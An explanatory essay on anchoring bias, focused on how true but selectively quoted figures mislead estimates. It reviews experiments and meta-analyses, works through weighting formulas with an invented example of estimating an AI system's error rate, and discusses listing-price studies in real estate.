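# Anchoring on true but selectively quoted numbers

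## What anchoring is, and how true numbers differ from arbitrary ones

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered, called the anchor. The anchor can be arbitrary, like a dice roll, but outside the laboratory it is more often relevant to the question, like the asking price of a house, the sentence a prosecutor demands, last year's profit, or the test score of an older AI model quoted beside the score of a new one. A relevant figure should have some influence on the estimate, but it can have too much, and often someone has chosen it from several true figures for the impression it would make.

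The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), an article about the mental shortcuts people use to estimate quantities and probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65, even though the number had no bearing on the question. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

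Most experiments since then have kept this two-step format. The comparative question ("Is the Eiffel Tower taller or shorter than 800 metres?") makes people consider the anchor, and the absolute question ("How tall is it?") shows whether the anchor has shifted their estimate. The anchor doesn't have to be believable. According to *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter on running such studies, researchers typically ask a separate group for estimates without an anchor, then set the high and low anchors one standard deviation above and below that group's average.

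Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, best known for its wheel experiment, also covers anchors that are neither random nor false. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same factors in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students multiplied the first few factors and then adjusted the result upward by far too little. The partial product they started from was correct arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman explained a betting experiment in the same way. Most people preferred to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90 percent red (a 48 percent chance) rather than on a single draw with a 50 percent chance. The 90 percent figure is true and relevant, but it seems to keep people's estimate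 for all seven draws too high.

### Arbitrary, false and chosen numbers

Suppose a client wants to know how far a building job will run over budget. The contractor's last five jobs ran over by 5, 20, 45, 30 and 25 percent, the 25 percent being the most recent. Three quite different numbers could anchor her estimate:

- An arbitrary number, such as the last two digits of her phone number. It carries no information about the job, so any movement towards it is error.
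- An informative but false number. The contractor claims that his most recent job ran over by 5 percent. If that were true, it would be a reason to expect a small overrun.
- A true but chosen number. The contractor describes the job that really did run over by 5 percent, shows her the invoices, and does not mention the other four.

Checking the facts corrects the false claim, because the client can call the last customer, hear "25 percent", and replace one number with the other. It doesn't correct the selectively quoted figure, and may lead her to trust the 5 percent more, since the invoices are genuine. Her mistake is a selection error. She treats the best of five results as typical, and she can't discover this by examining that one job, however closely. The evidence is in the four jobs she hasn't heard about and the contractor's reason for picking this one, so she would have to ask how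 many jobs there were and how he chose. Once she knows, she can use the 5 percent as the lowest of five results.

Over-weighting is a separate mistake, and it can happen even when the contractor doesn't choose the figure to mislead. If he had picked one of the five jobs at random, that job would still be weak evidence about the next, and a client who settled close to its figure would have given it too much weight. The effects of the two errors can also add up.

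Bias is easier to measure when the anchor is arbitrary, such as a number from a wheel of fortune. A random number should not move a judge's estimate, so any movement towards it counts as bias. An informative number should move the estimate, and working out how far requires a formula that weighs the number's reliability against the judge's own evidence. Psychologists therefore have a good reason to have worked so much with arbitrary anchors, but as a result much of the evidence concerns a kind of number that sellers and prosecutors rarely use. Whether the findings carry over depends partly on why anchors work, which is not fully settled after fifty years of research.

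### Rival explanations and their failed tests

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move away from it, and stop too soon. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, activation, and the construction of values*, trace it to Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971 and to the 1974 article. Epley and Gilovich later described adjustment as a loop in which a person tests whether the anchor is a plausible answer, takes a step away if it is not, and repeats this until a value seems plausible. Since plausible values form a range, people stop near the end closest to the anchor, which is the top for a high anchor and the bottom for a low one.

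In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested a prediction that follows from this. If total adjustment is the number of steps times the size of a step, people who run out of time should take fewer steps and end up closer to the anchor. Four preregistered studies with 898 participants found no such effect. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints set at about twice or half the true length. Estimates after high hints were on average 1,567 km longer than estimates after low hints, a very large anchoring effect. The effect was 1,629 km with a two-minute limit and 1,507 km without one, a difference well within chance. The limit cut the median time from 266 to 124 seconds, but this does not guarantee that people took fewer steps, since they may have adjusted faster. Two other studies replaced the typed answer with a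 visual scale or a choice between two options. The usual anchoring effect did not appear in either, and on the visual scale high anchors produced lower estimates. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the model, though they still think that some adjustment model has the best prospects.

Selective accessibility, for many years the main rival explanation, attributes anchoring to memory. To decide whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than 800 metres, people consider whether it could *be* 800 metres, which brings to mind facts that fit an enormous tower. Those facts are still easy to recall when people are then asked the absolute question, how tall the tower is, and they bias the answer. Bahník and Strack (2016) reasoned that the comparison should add nothing if the absolute question would have brought the same facts to mind anyway. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines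 the anchoring effect*, they reported that such overlap weakened anchoring, which gives the theory some support.

Other tests have not supported this account. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce a result from *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* that had appeared to be a signature of the mechanism. Four experiments failed to reproduce it, as did a fifth that used a different method. They also concluded that some such tests had a shaky theoretical basis, so the failures count somewhat less against the theory, which may not have implied the predicted result. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* describes a more direct test, in which people name an example of the target's category right after the comparison, to see whether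 a high anchor brings large examples to mind.

The third account, scale distortion, comes from Frederick and Mochon (2012), who propose that an anchor changes how large a number seems without changing how a person pictures the object. After 800 metres, 300 metres seems small, so a person picturing a very tall tower gives a larger number for the same picture. One finding supports this account: an anchor shifts the estimated price of a camera about as much when people first compare the anchor with the price of a GPS device as when they compare it with the price of the camera. Facts about cameras can hardly explain the shift after the GPS comparison.

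If anchors work by distorting the scale, a later number on the same scale should distort it again and wipe out the first anchor's effect. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this on 512 people in Prague. They compared thirteen objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and Angel Falls, with random numbers from 1 to 1,000 drawn on a simulated slot machine. After all thirteen comparisons, they estimated the objects' sizes in metres in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres always came between an anchor and its estimate. Estimates were still about 234 metres higher with the highest possible anchor than with the lowest. The previous object's anchor had an effect of 18 metres, which could easily be chance. Bahník does not claim to have ruled out scale distortion, because people might have formed their estimates during the comparisons and remembered them. He also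 grants that scale distortion explains why estimating one animal's weight shifts the next estimate of a different animal's weight, which the other accounts struggle to explain.

People may also move towards a number simply because they take it for a hint. Bahník points out that experimenters usually exclude this explanation by telling participants that the anchor is random. Nobody can or should exclude it for a true figure, because a true figure is a hint. Listeners sensibly assume that people mention numbers because they are relevant, so a true figure has an extra source of influence that a dice roll lacks, whichever of the other mechanisms turns out to be real. A speaker who selects the number exploits that assumption.

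### How large the effect is, and for which numbers

The evidence for anchoring is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten in *Management Science*, collected 2,601 effect sizes. The 1,280 that compare a high anchor with a low one average g = 0.825, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. The average stays large after corrections for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results), which Schley and Weingarten describe as extensive.

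Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a g of 0.825 means that the high-anchor group's average is 16.5 points higher. If both groups' estimates follow bell curves of equal width, about four in five people in the low-anchor group would fall below the high-anchor group's average. That is a big effect for psychology. But g measures only how far apart the groups ended up, not how far apart they should have been, so when an anchor is informative, a large g could reflect bias, good sense, or some of each.

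The results behind this average also vary widely. Schley and Weingarten report an I² of about 94 percent, which means that nearly all the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The effect was weaker or absent for random numbers, for anchors from a different dimension than the estimate, and for incidental numbers, which people see but don't compare with anything. It was also smaller in studies that paid people for accuracy or tried to debias them. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* points to a much larger replication of one incidental-anchor experiment, which found no effect.

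Those patterns compare studies that differ in many ways at once, so some of them may have other causes. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered test on 1,968 people in which the researchers varied the conditions themselves. Debiasing again reduced anchoring, and so did making the anchor less diagnostic, that is, less informative about the answer. Incentives had little or no influence, which agrees with Tversky and Kahneman's original observation and suggests that the smaller effects in paid studies had some other source. Extreme anchors and mental distraction enlarged the effect, and people who felt they knew more about the subject moved less. (An earlier preprint of the meta-analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, describes a metastudy with exactly the same number of participants, so the two are probably one body of evidence.)

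The finding about knowledge fits with Lee and Morewedge's *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (2022). In 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, they found larger anchoring effects for larger quantities, such as fuller arrays of dots. They argue that people perceive large magnitudes less exactly, so more values seem plausible and the anchor can shift estimates further. A quoted figure should then influence a listener most when she has little independent evidence, which is also when she has most reason to rely on it.

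Whether an anchor is random matters a good deal for prices. In a well-known experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, a random number shifted what people would pay for ordinary goods. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects for common market goods and none for lotteries, according to their summary quoted in *Replicating anchoring effects* on Jason Collins's blog. *Anchoring in economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) is a meta-analysis of studies of willingness to pay and willingness to accept (the lowest price at which an owner would sell), and it compares random anchors with non-random ones. Pooling the two without that comparison would be misleading, because a shopper has no reason to heed random digits but a fairly good reason to heed a price tag. A failed replication with random digits is therefore weak evidence that price tags are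 harmless. Nor would a strong effect of price tags be much evidence that shoppers are irrational.

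## How to tell whether a true number has pulled an estimate too far

Calling a movement towards an informative number excessive requires a standard for how far the estimate should have moved. Statistics supplies one for the simplest case, in which a person has an estimate of her own and hears one other number:

estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × quoted figure

w = precision of the quoted figure ÷ (precision of the quoted figure + precision of the own estimate)

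Here w is the weight of the quoted figure, from 0 to 1. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, and the variance is the average squared difference between a number and the quantity it estimates. If the two numbers are equally precise, w is 0.5 and the best estimate lies halfway between them. If the quoted figure typically misses by twice as much as the person's own estimate, its variance is four times as large and w falls to 0.2. This choice of w minimizes the average squared error of the combined estimate if neither number tends to be too high or too low and their errors are independent. If the person's own estimate already draws on the same past cases as the quoted figure, using the formula unchanged would count that evidence twice.

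When the quoted figure is true, its variance comes from differences between cases, so auditing the figure would not reduce that variance.

The formula measures how well a way of weighing numbers works over many cases. In a single case, a bad way of weighing them can still produce a good estimate by luck. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from an experiment by Russo and Schoemaker on the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. The correct year is 451, but people's average estimate without an anchor was about 953, and the anchors were usually closer to the truth.

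### Five true error rates

Suppose an overseer has to estimate the error rate of a new AI system (all figures here are invented). Five earlier systems had error rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 percent, averaging 3.2 percent. Her own test of the new system suggests 2 percent. Suppose too that the evidence from earlier systems should get a weight of 0.5. If she knows all five rates and uses their mean, her estimate is 2.6 percent.

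A competitor who wants the new system refused tells her only about the system with 6 percent. She again gives the figure she hears a weight of 0.5 and arrives at 4.0 percent. Because the weight is unchanged, the whole increase of 1.4 points is selection error. If the 6 percent impresses her enough that she gives it a weight of 0.7, she arrives at 4.8 percent, and the additional 0.8 points come from over-weighting.

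| Figure from earlier systems | Weight | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five (3.2%) | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Highest alone (6%) | 0.5 | 4.0% |
| Highest alone (6%) | 0.7 | 4.8% |
| Lowest alone (1%) | 0.5 | 1.5% |

If she refuses any system with an estimated error rate above 3 percent, the competitor's true statement has changed her decision. The developer could have lowered her estimate to 1.5 percent by quoting the 1 percent figure instead.

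In general terms:

selection error = w × (quoted figure − mean of all the figures)

over-weighting = (weight given − weight deserved) × (quoted figure − own estimate)

The split depends somewhat on the order of the calculation. If she had first given the mean a weight of 0.7, she would have reached 2.84 percent, an over-weighting error of only 0.24 points. Replacing the mean with the 6 percent would then have added 1.96 points, for the same total of 2.2. The two errors reinforce each other because the weight multiplies the distortion from the selection.

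Using a weight of 0.5 throughout keeps the comparison simple, but an average of five figures should get more weight than a single one. Suppose the error rates of similar systems, including the new one, vary around a common average with variance V. The difference between a single earlier rate and the new system's rate then has a variance of 2V, because both deviate from the average. For the mean of five earlier rates, the variance is only 1.2V. If 0.5 is the right weight for a single rate, the mean should get 0.625, which makes the proper estimate 2.75 percent and the selection error 1.25 points.

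### What a speaker gains by choosing, and what a listener can recover

The advantage of choosing which figure to quote grows slowly with the number available. If the figures come from a normal distribution, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of ten 1.54, the highest of twenty 1.87 and the highest of a hundred 2.51. If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points and the listener gives the quoted figure a weight of 0.5, quoting the highest figure raises the listener's estimate by an average of 1.16 percentage points when there are five to choose from and 1.54 when there are ten.

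A speaker therefore doesn't need a long record to mislead. He may have more figures to choose from than there are past systems, because he can also pick the period, the test and the definition of an error. Error rates often have a long upper tail, so the highest figure can be further above the average than a normal distribution implies.

A listener who knows how the speaker picked the figure can undo much of its pull. Suppose the overseer learns that 6 percent was the highest of five rates and knows from experience that such rates have a standard deviation of about 2 points. Her best guess for their average is then 6 − 1.16 × 2, or about 3.7 percent. With a weight of 0.5, her estimate becomes 2.8 percent, close to the 2.6 percent she would have reached with all five rates. If she wrongly believed that he had ten rates to choose from, she would subtract 3.1 points and end at about 2.5 percent.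 Even a poor guess about the number of rates gives her a much better estimate than treating the figure as typical.

On the same assumptions, a figure known to be the highest of five is better evidence about the average than a figure picked at random, because the highest of five varies less from one set of five to the next (its variance is about 45 percent of a single figure's). The harm therefore comes from hiding the selection. In practice the overseer will rarely know the spread or the size of the pool, and a competitor has little reason to tell her. She can still treat 6 percent as a probable ceiling, since he would presumably have quoted 9 percent if he had it.

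People may not make this kind of correction. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, Weber and Röseler (2025) explained anchoring to participants before a quiz and asked them not to let the anchors influence them. High anchors still produced significantly higher estimates on 14 of the 17 questions they analysed. But a general warning doesn't give people the information they need to calculate a correction, so the result doesn't show that someone who hears "this was the highest of five" would fail to discount the number.

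### What the anchoring index measures

Researchers usually want to know how strongly an anchor moved a group of people, and the most common measure is the anchoring index. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, introduced the method behind it, with anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of an unanchored group's estimates. According to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that repeats classic experiments with AI agents as participants, the original study had 53 Berkeley students in the unanchored group, 103 in the anchored group and 15 quantities. The index is:

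anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

It is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if people simply adopt them. Many researchers use means instead of medians.

The index estimates the weight people gave the number in the weighting formula. Suppose people are randomly assigned to see the high or low anchor, so that both groups would have had the same average estimate without an anchor, and everyone gives the anchor the weight w. Subtracting the low-anchor group's average from the high-anchor group's cancels out their own estimates and leaves w × (high anchor − low anchor). Dividing by the distance between the anchors then gives w. Whether w was too large depends on how much weight the number deserved, which the index doesn't measure.

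In *The anchoring effect in real estate decisions*, Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026) asked 170 Polish property professionals to value a flat from a short description. The description ended with a proposed price of 139,000 zloty for some and 295,000 for the others. The two groups' average valuations were 195,882 and 267,508 zloty. The averages differed by 71,626 zloty and the proposed prices by 156,000, so the index is 46 percent.

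Suppose proposed prices are usually off from a flat's value by about as much as a professional's unaided estimate. The right weight for the price is then 50 percent, and the professionals moved slightly too little. If proposed prices are usually off by three times as much, the right weight is 10 percent, and the professionals moved far too much. Kazak and colleagues had invented both prices, setting them six standard deviations above and below the average valuation of five experts. A price so far from what the description suggested should have made a professional suspicious, so over-weighting seems more likely, but that conclusion is based on how extreme the prices were, not on the 46 percent.

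The single percentage also hides a difference between the two groups. The five experts had valued the flat at 217,000 zloty on average. Measured from that average, the low price pulled valuations 27 percent of the way towards itself, and the high price pulled them 65 percent. An average of five valuations is a rough baseline, but error in the baseline alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

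People who had more reason to move toward a number can have a higher index. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an index for list prices of 67 percent among estate agents and 86 percent among undergraduates. The students' unanchored estimates showed that they had no idea of the value, and the paper suggests that they relied on the list price deliberately. By the formula, someone whose own estimate is very imprecise should give a list price most of the weight. Similarly, *Fooling with facts* (2019) reports a mean index of 0.61 in an online experiment with 13,000 predictions, compared with 0.49 in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study. The hints in the online experiment usually contained information about past outcomes, and the paper attributes the large index partly to their apparent relevance.

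The index also cannot reveal a selection error, because it contains no information about the figures that people didn't see. Suppose half of a group of overseers hear only that an earlier system had an error rate of 1 percent, and the other half hear only of a rate of 6 percent. If they give that figure a weight of 0.5, their estimates move to 1.5 and 4.0 percent. The index is 2.5 ÷ 5, or 0.5, which is exactly the weight a single figure deserves. Yet both halves are well away from the 2.6 percent they would have reached with all five rates.

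The index also tells us little about any one person. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, collected data from 41 studies with 9,825 participants and looked at whether people who stayed close to the anchor on one question also did so on others. The average correlation was about 0.13. Weber and Röseler tried four ways of scoring individuals in their own experiment, and the best had a reliability of 0.15, where 1 is perfect. An anchoring test would therefore be poor at identifying which overseers a quoted figure would mislead.

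### Evidence that people move too little

Research on how people use advice suggests that they often move too little toward another person's number. In a typical study, a participant estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise her own. Because the experimenters know her first estimate, they can calculate the weight she gave the advice by dividing the distance she moved by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) measured this weight in three studies and found that people tend to discount advice relative to their own opinion, which is now known as egocentric discounting. *Seeking advice* describes this as the most consistent finding in the field, even though averaging the two estimates is usually the most successful strategy.

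This is better evidence of error than most anchoring studies offer, because it compares people with a standard. The right weight can't always be calculated, since it depends on how accurate the adviser is. If the adviser is an expert, even an equal split between the advice and one's own estimate gives the advice too little weight. But *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on the subject, reports that in studies where the right weight can be calculated, including Yaniv and Kleinberger's, people give advice less weight than they should.

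The shortfall grows with the number of advisers. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether they receive two, four or eight. If every opinion is as good as one's own and the errors are independent, the others together should get two thirds of the weight when there are two, four fifths when there are four and eight ninths when there are eight. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, found that participants gained substantially from advice, but less than they could have.

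Part of the conflict with anchoring research disappears once the standards are compared, because the same habit would produce both findings. Someone who gives every number she hears a weight of 0.3 would be biased in an experiment with a wheel of fortune, where the number deserves no weight, and stubborn in an experiment with advice from an equally well-informed person, where the advice deserves a weight of 0.5.

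Advice studies also differ from standard anchoring experiments in the order of events. Most advice studies follow what Yaniv calls a "decide-advice-revise" procedure, in which people form an opinion before they hear anyone else's, whereas people in a standard anchoring experiment see the number first. Röseler, Weber and colleagues point out that an initial estimate may act as a second anchor, so a person who sticks to it and ignores the advice is arguably anchored too, on her own estimate. An overseer who writes down 2 percent before she hears about the 6 percent may well move toward it less than one who hears about the 6 percent first.

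Another difference is what people know about the reasons behind each number. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel suggest that people discount others' opinions because they know the reasons for their own but not for anyone else's. Participants in anchoring experiments often have no reasons of their own to weigh against the number, since they tend to be asked about things they know little about. People might discount a documented error rate less than they would an opinion, because they can see the evidence for it. This is a guess, though, because these studies concern opinions, not records.

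Discounting advice may also be a sensible defence. People would earn more in the experiments if they took more advice, but *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, from the same thesis, argues that they bring habits from a world where too much trust can do great harm. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* makes a similar argument on evolutionary grounds, since other people may try to mislead us and our own minds generally don't. It is unclear how well this defence works against a true figure. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers' reputations form quickly and that a good one may be easier to lose than to gain. A speaker who quotes only true figures gives listeners few chances to catch him in an error, so he could keep his reputation while choosing figures to sway them.

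Even a listener who discounts what she hears can end up too far in the speaker's direction. If the overseer gives the 6 percent a weight of only 0.3, she gets an estimate of 3.2 percent, still 0.6 points above the 2.6 percent that all five rates would support. She would have to cut the weight to 0.15 to reach 2.6 percent. The advice studies are therefore a good reason to doubt that people generally over-weight what others tell them, but much less reason to dismiss selection error.

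### Anchoring as a sensible use of limited time

Lieder and colleagues defend anchoring on different grounds. They accept that people adjust too little to reach the most accurate estimate, but argue that greater accuracy may not be worth the time. In their model, a person starts from the anchor and repeatedly considers a small change to her estimate, which she is more likely to accept if it leads to a more plausible value. After enough steps, the estimate would be right on average, wherever she started. But each step takes time, so she takes the number of steps that minimises the combined penalty for time spent and expected error. They show that this number is small, which leaves the estimate biased towards the anchor. They use this single principle to account for ten known anchoring phenomena, including the larger effect on people who know little about the subject.

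*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman, 2018) tested the model by varying the penalties for time and error. Participants studied a bus timetable and ten earlier departures, then predicted when a commuter's bus would leave. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, in some they lost 10 points for every minute of error, and in others they lost both or neither. The table shows how far they moved from their starting point toward the actual departure time, as a share of the full distance.

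| | Errors free | Errors costly |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor supplied, time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| No anchor supplied, time costly | 19.6% | 42.5% |
| Anchor supplied, time free | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Anchor supplied, time costly | 24.5% | 32.0% |

People adjusted more when the penalty for errors was high and less when the penalty for time was high, as the model predicts, both from their own starting points and from anchors that the experimenters supplied. Only the differences between conditions bear on the theory, not the percentages themselves, because each actual departure was partly a matter of chance and even an ideal forecaster would have fallen short of 100 percent. The experiment had just two levels of each penalty, and Lieder and colleagues concede that people may simply be switching between a fast and a slow way of estimating. The river-length studies described earlier, in which a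 time limit had no effect on anchoring, are harder to reconcile with the model, although a deadline is not quite the same as a penalty for every second.

If the model is right, it is reasonable to accept some bias in exchange for a quick answer when little is at stake. An overseer deciding whether to approve a system has more at stake, so the model implies that she should spend longer and adjust further. Lieder and colleagues also cite experiments by Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson in which wanting to be accurate increased adjustment only when people knew which way to adjust. If the overseer knew who chose a figure, and why, she would often know which way to adjust.

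The model takes the anchor as given, and Lieder and colleagues leave open whether people choose their anchors rationally. They justify the use of other people's numbers as anchors by the listener's usual assumption that speakers are cooperative and relevant, and for this reason they expect anchoring to be more benign outside the laboratory. But a competitor who quotes the worst of five results is being relevant without being cooperative. Lieder and colleagues also mention evidence that people ignore anchors they find implausible, but this offers little protection against a genuine, documented result. Under the model, the listener may well not be at fault, because she was following a policy that usually works, but her estimate is still 1.4 points too high.

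### Three ways to study true numbers

Experimenters can measure how strongly informative numbers affect people by assigning false values to a cue that people normally have reason to trust. Kazak and colleagues did this with the proposed price of the flat. Because each participant sees a randomly assigned value, the difference between the groups must come from the number. The design can't measure selection error, because the values aren't selected from a set of true figures. It can reveal over-weighting only if the researchers also know how reliable the cue normally is.

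Accidental errors in real figures, such as those in Maryland's sentencing worksheets, create natural experiments in which the decisions have real consequences. Two comparable cases receive different numbers because somebody made an error. If the errors are unrelated to anything else about the cases, researchers can use them to measure how far the number itself moves the decision. This doesn't prove that the decision-maker was unreasonable, since she had no way of knowing that the number was wrong. If errors are rare, she may be right to rely on such numbers as much as she does.

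Only the remaining design, varying which true figures people see, tests selective quotation directly. An experimenter could give all participants the same test result for a new system, then show some of them all five earlier error rates, some only the highest, 6 percent, and some the 6 percent with a note that it was the highest of five. The difference between the estimates of people who saw all five rates and those who saw the 6 percent without the note would measure how far the selective quotation misled people. The estimates of those who saw the note would show how much disclosure reduces that error. To separate over-weighting from selection error, another group would need to see one rate drawn at random. The experimenter would also need to control the reliability of every number, so that the weight it deserves can be calculated. Experiments that vary the earlier awards people see before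 they set damages use part of this design.

Studying the figures that interested parties actually quote can't show on its own whether a number has pulled an estimate too far. A competitor who quotes the 6 percent probably has other arguments against the new system, some of them good, and an overseer who rejects the system may have been persuaded by those.

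## House valuations: listing prices and the judgement of estate agents

Almost everyone who values a house for sale has seen its listing price, and the seller who set that price usually wants as much for the house as possible. In 1987 Northcraft and Neale published an experiment on how much the listing price influences estate agents' valuations. They had agents visit real houses in Tucson, Arizona, and gave different agents different listing prices for the same house.

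Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes the procedure. Dozens of agents toured one of two houses that were on the market, one with an official appraisal of $74,900 and the other with an appraisal of $135,000. They had twenty minutes to walk through and around the house. They also had a ten-page packet containing everything agents normally use to value a home, apart from the official appraisal. It included details of other houses for sale in the neighbourhood and of recent sales nearby. All the agents who visited a given house got the same packet, except that its listing price was 11 to 12 percent below the appraisal for some, 4 percent below for others, and 4 percent or 11 to 12 percent above for the rest. The agents then gave four estimates. Their averages for the more expensive house were:

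| Average estimate | Listed at $119,900 | Listed at $129,900 | Listed at $139,900 | Listed at $149,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraised value | $114,204 | $126,772 | $125,041 | $128,754 |
| Suitable selling price | $117,745 | $127,836 | $128,530 | $130,981 |
| Reasonable purchase price | $111,454 | $123,209 | $124,653 | $127,318 |
| Lowest acceptable offer | $111,136 | $122,254 | $121,884 | $123,818 |

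Every average is below the listing price those agents saw, so on the whole each group thought the house overpriced. The listing price still influenced them. The highest and lowest listing prices are $30,000 apart and the matching appraisals are $14,550 apart, which makes the anchoring index 49 percent. The index for the other three estimates is between 42 and 53 percent. Results for the cheaper house were similar, and Chapman and Johnson note that students who took part were also influenced.

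Most of the increase in average appraisals came between the first and second listing prices, where they rose by $12,568. They rose by only $1,982 over the next $20,000 of listing price. Perhaps agents suspect a problem with the house when the price is low, but see a high price only as a sign that the seller is optimistic. However, dozens of agents were split between two houses and four prices, so the groups were small, and a few pessimists in the lowest-price group could have produced the same pattern. Among the Polish property professionals described earlier, the high price had a stronger effect than the low one.

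When Northcraft and Neale asked the agents for their three main considerations, only one in ten mentioned the listing price. Plous thinks that many were unaware of its influence, though he grants that some may have been reluctant to admit relying on somebody else's figure. Others may have considered the listing price without ranking it among their top three.

The listing price could also influence an agent without appearing among her reasons. Chapman and Johnson propose that an anchor makes people attend to the features of an object that fit it, a mechanism close to selective accessibility. An agent who has read "$149,900", for example, might pay more attention to the new kitchen than to the old roof, and then truthfully report that she based her valuation on the kitchen. In Chapman and Johnson's experiments, prompting people to consider features that didn't fit the anchor reduced its effect.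 Prompting them to consider features that did fit made no difference, presumably because they were already doing so. Later tests of selective accessibility have had mixed results, which is a reason for some caution about this explanation.

Plous similarly recommends that anyone valuing a house that seems grossly overpriced first imagine how it would look at a surprisingly low price. The low price is a counter-anchor, a second number meant to offset the first. Plous offers this as advice, not as a tested method.

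### Should the listing price be irrelevant?

A house's listing price is some evidence of its value. The seller has lived in the house and knows things about it that a visitor won't notice in twenty minutes, and her agent has probably compared it with others nearby. Someone who knows only that one house is listed at $150,000 and another at $120,000 should expect the first to be worth more. Chapman and Johnson describe the Tucson result as an influence of the listing price "even though it should be irrelevant to the appraised value", which is hard to accept as a claim about real markets. They themselves say that anchors in everyday life may be informative. Unlike people who watch a wheel of fortune spin, the Tucson agents had no reason to think the number arbitrary, since as far as they knew the listing price was genuine.

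If the official appraisal of $135,000 is the standard, the agents arguably gave the listing price too little weight rather than too much. All four of their average appraisals were below that figure. The shortfall was $20,796 among agents who saw the lowest listing price and $6,246 among those who saw the highest, whose average was the most accurate. Slightly more weight on the listing price would have brought all four averages closer to the official figure. This doesn't prove that listing prices are good evidence in general, because Northcraft and Neale had set them all within 12 percent of the appraisal, and an appraisal is itself only a professional opinion.

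A better argument for ignoring the listing price is that a valuation should be independent of it. Suppose a seller asks $300,000 and a lender orders a valuation as a check. The valuer's own evidence points to $240,000, but she gives the asking price half the weight and reports $270,000. The lender assumes the two figures are independent and averages them to get $285,000, unknowingly giving the seller's number three quarters of the weight. Even if $270,000 is a better estimate than $240,000, it is less useful as a check on the asking price because it is partly based on that price.

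So whether the Tucson agents made a mistake depends on what their valuations were for. The experiment clearly shows that the listing price influenced them, but it is much weaker evidence that they made a mistake.

Later work on property professionals has much the same limitation. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, for instance, compared agents with undergraduates using high and low list prices, and found an anchoring index of 67 percent for the agents. The paper attributes this to an unconscious influence on fast, automatic thinking ("System 1"). But the index would be the same if the agents had consciously decided that list prices are a good guide.

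Black (1997), in *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited*, found that negotiators who knew the property business often gave less weight to pricing information that was hard to process, and based their expectations on the seller's asking price instead. This is closer to evidence of an error. The asking price may be reasonable to use, but using it to avoid working through better evidence is harder to defend, at least when a lot of money is at stake.

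### What the listing price does to the sale price

If real buyers reacted as the Tucson agents did, sellers could make thousands of dollars by setting higher listing prices. Bucchianeri and Minson (2013), in *A Homeowner's Dilemma*, looked for this effect in more than 14,000 home sales. The sales were of single-family houses in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania from 2005 to 2009, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters.

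Existing theories made conflicting predictions about how a home's listing price affects its sale price. Much of housing economics treats the sale price as a function of the property and its neighbourhood, leaving no role for the listing price. Anchoring research implies that a higher listing price should raise the sale price. Research on auctions suggests the reverse, because a low starting price can attract bidders, whose interest attracts others.

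Simply comparing listing and sale prices can't show whether a higher listing price raises the sale price, since big houses in good areas have high prices of both kinds. Bucchianeri and Minson therefore controlled for each property's observable features, its location and the timing of the sale, and found that houses with higher listing prices sold for slightly more. For the average home, over-pricing by 10 to 20 percent raised the sale price by $117 to $163.

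Over-pricing a $200,000 house by 10 to 20 percent adds $20,000 to $40,000 to the listing price. At the Tucson index of 49 percent, that would raise the sale price by roughly $10,000 to $20,000, about a hundred times the increase Bucchianeri and Minson found. Their increase works out to about half a cent for every extra dollar the seller asked.

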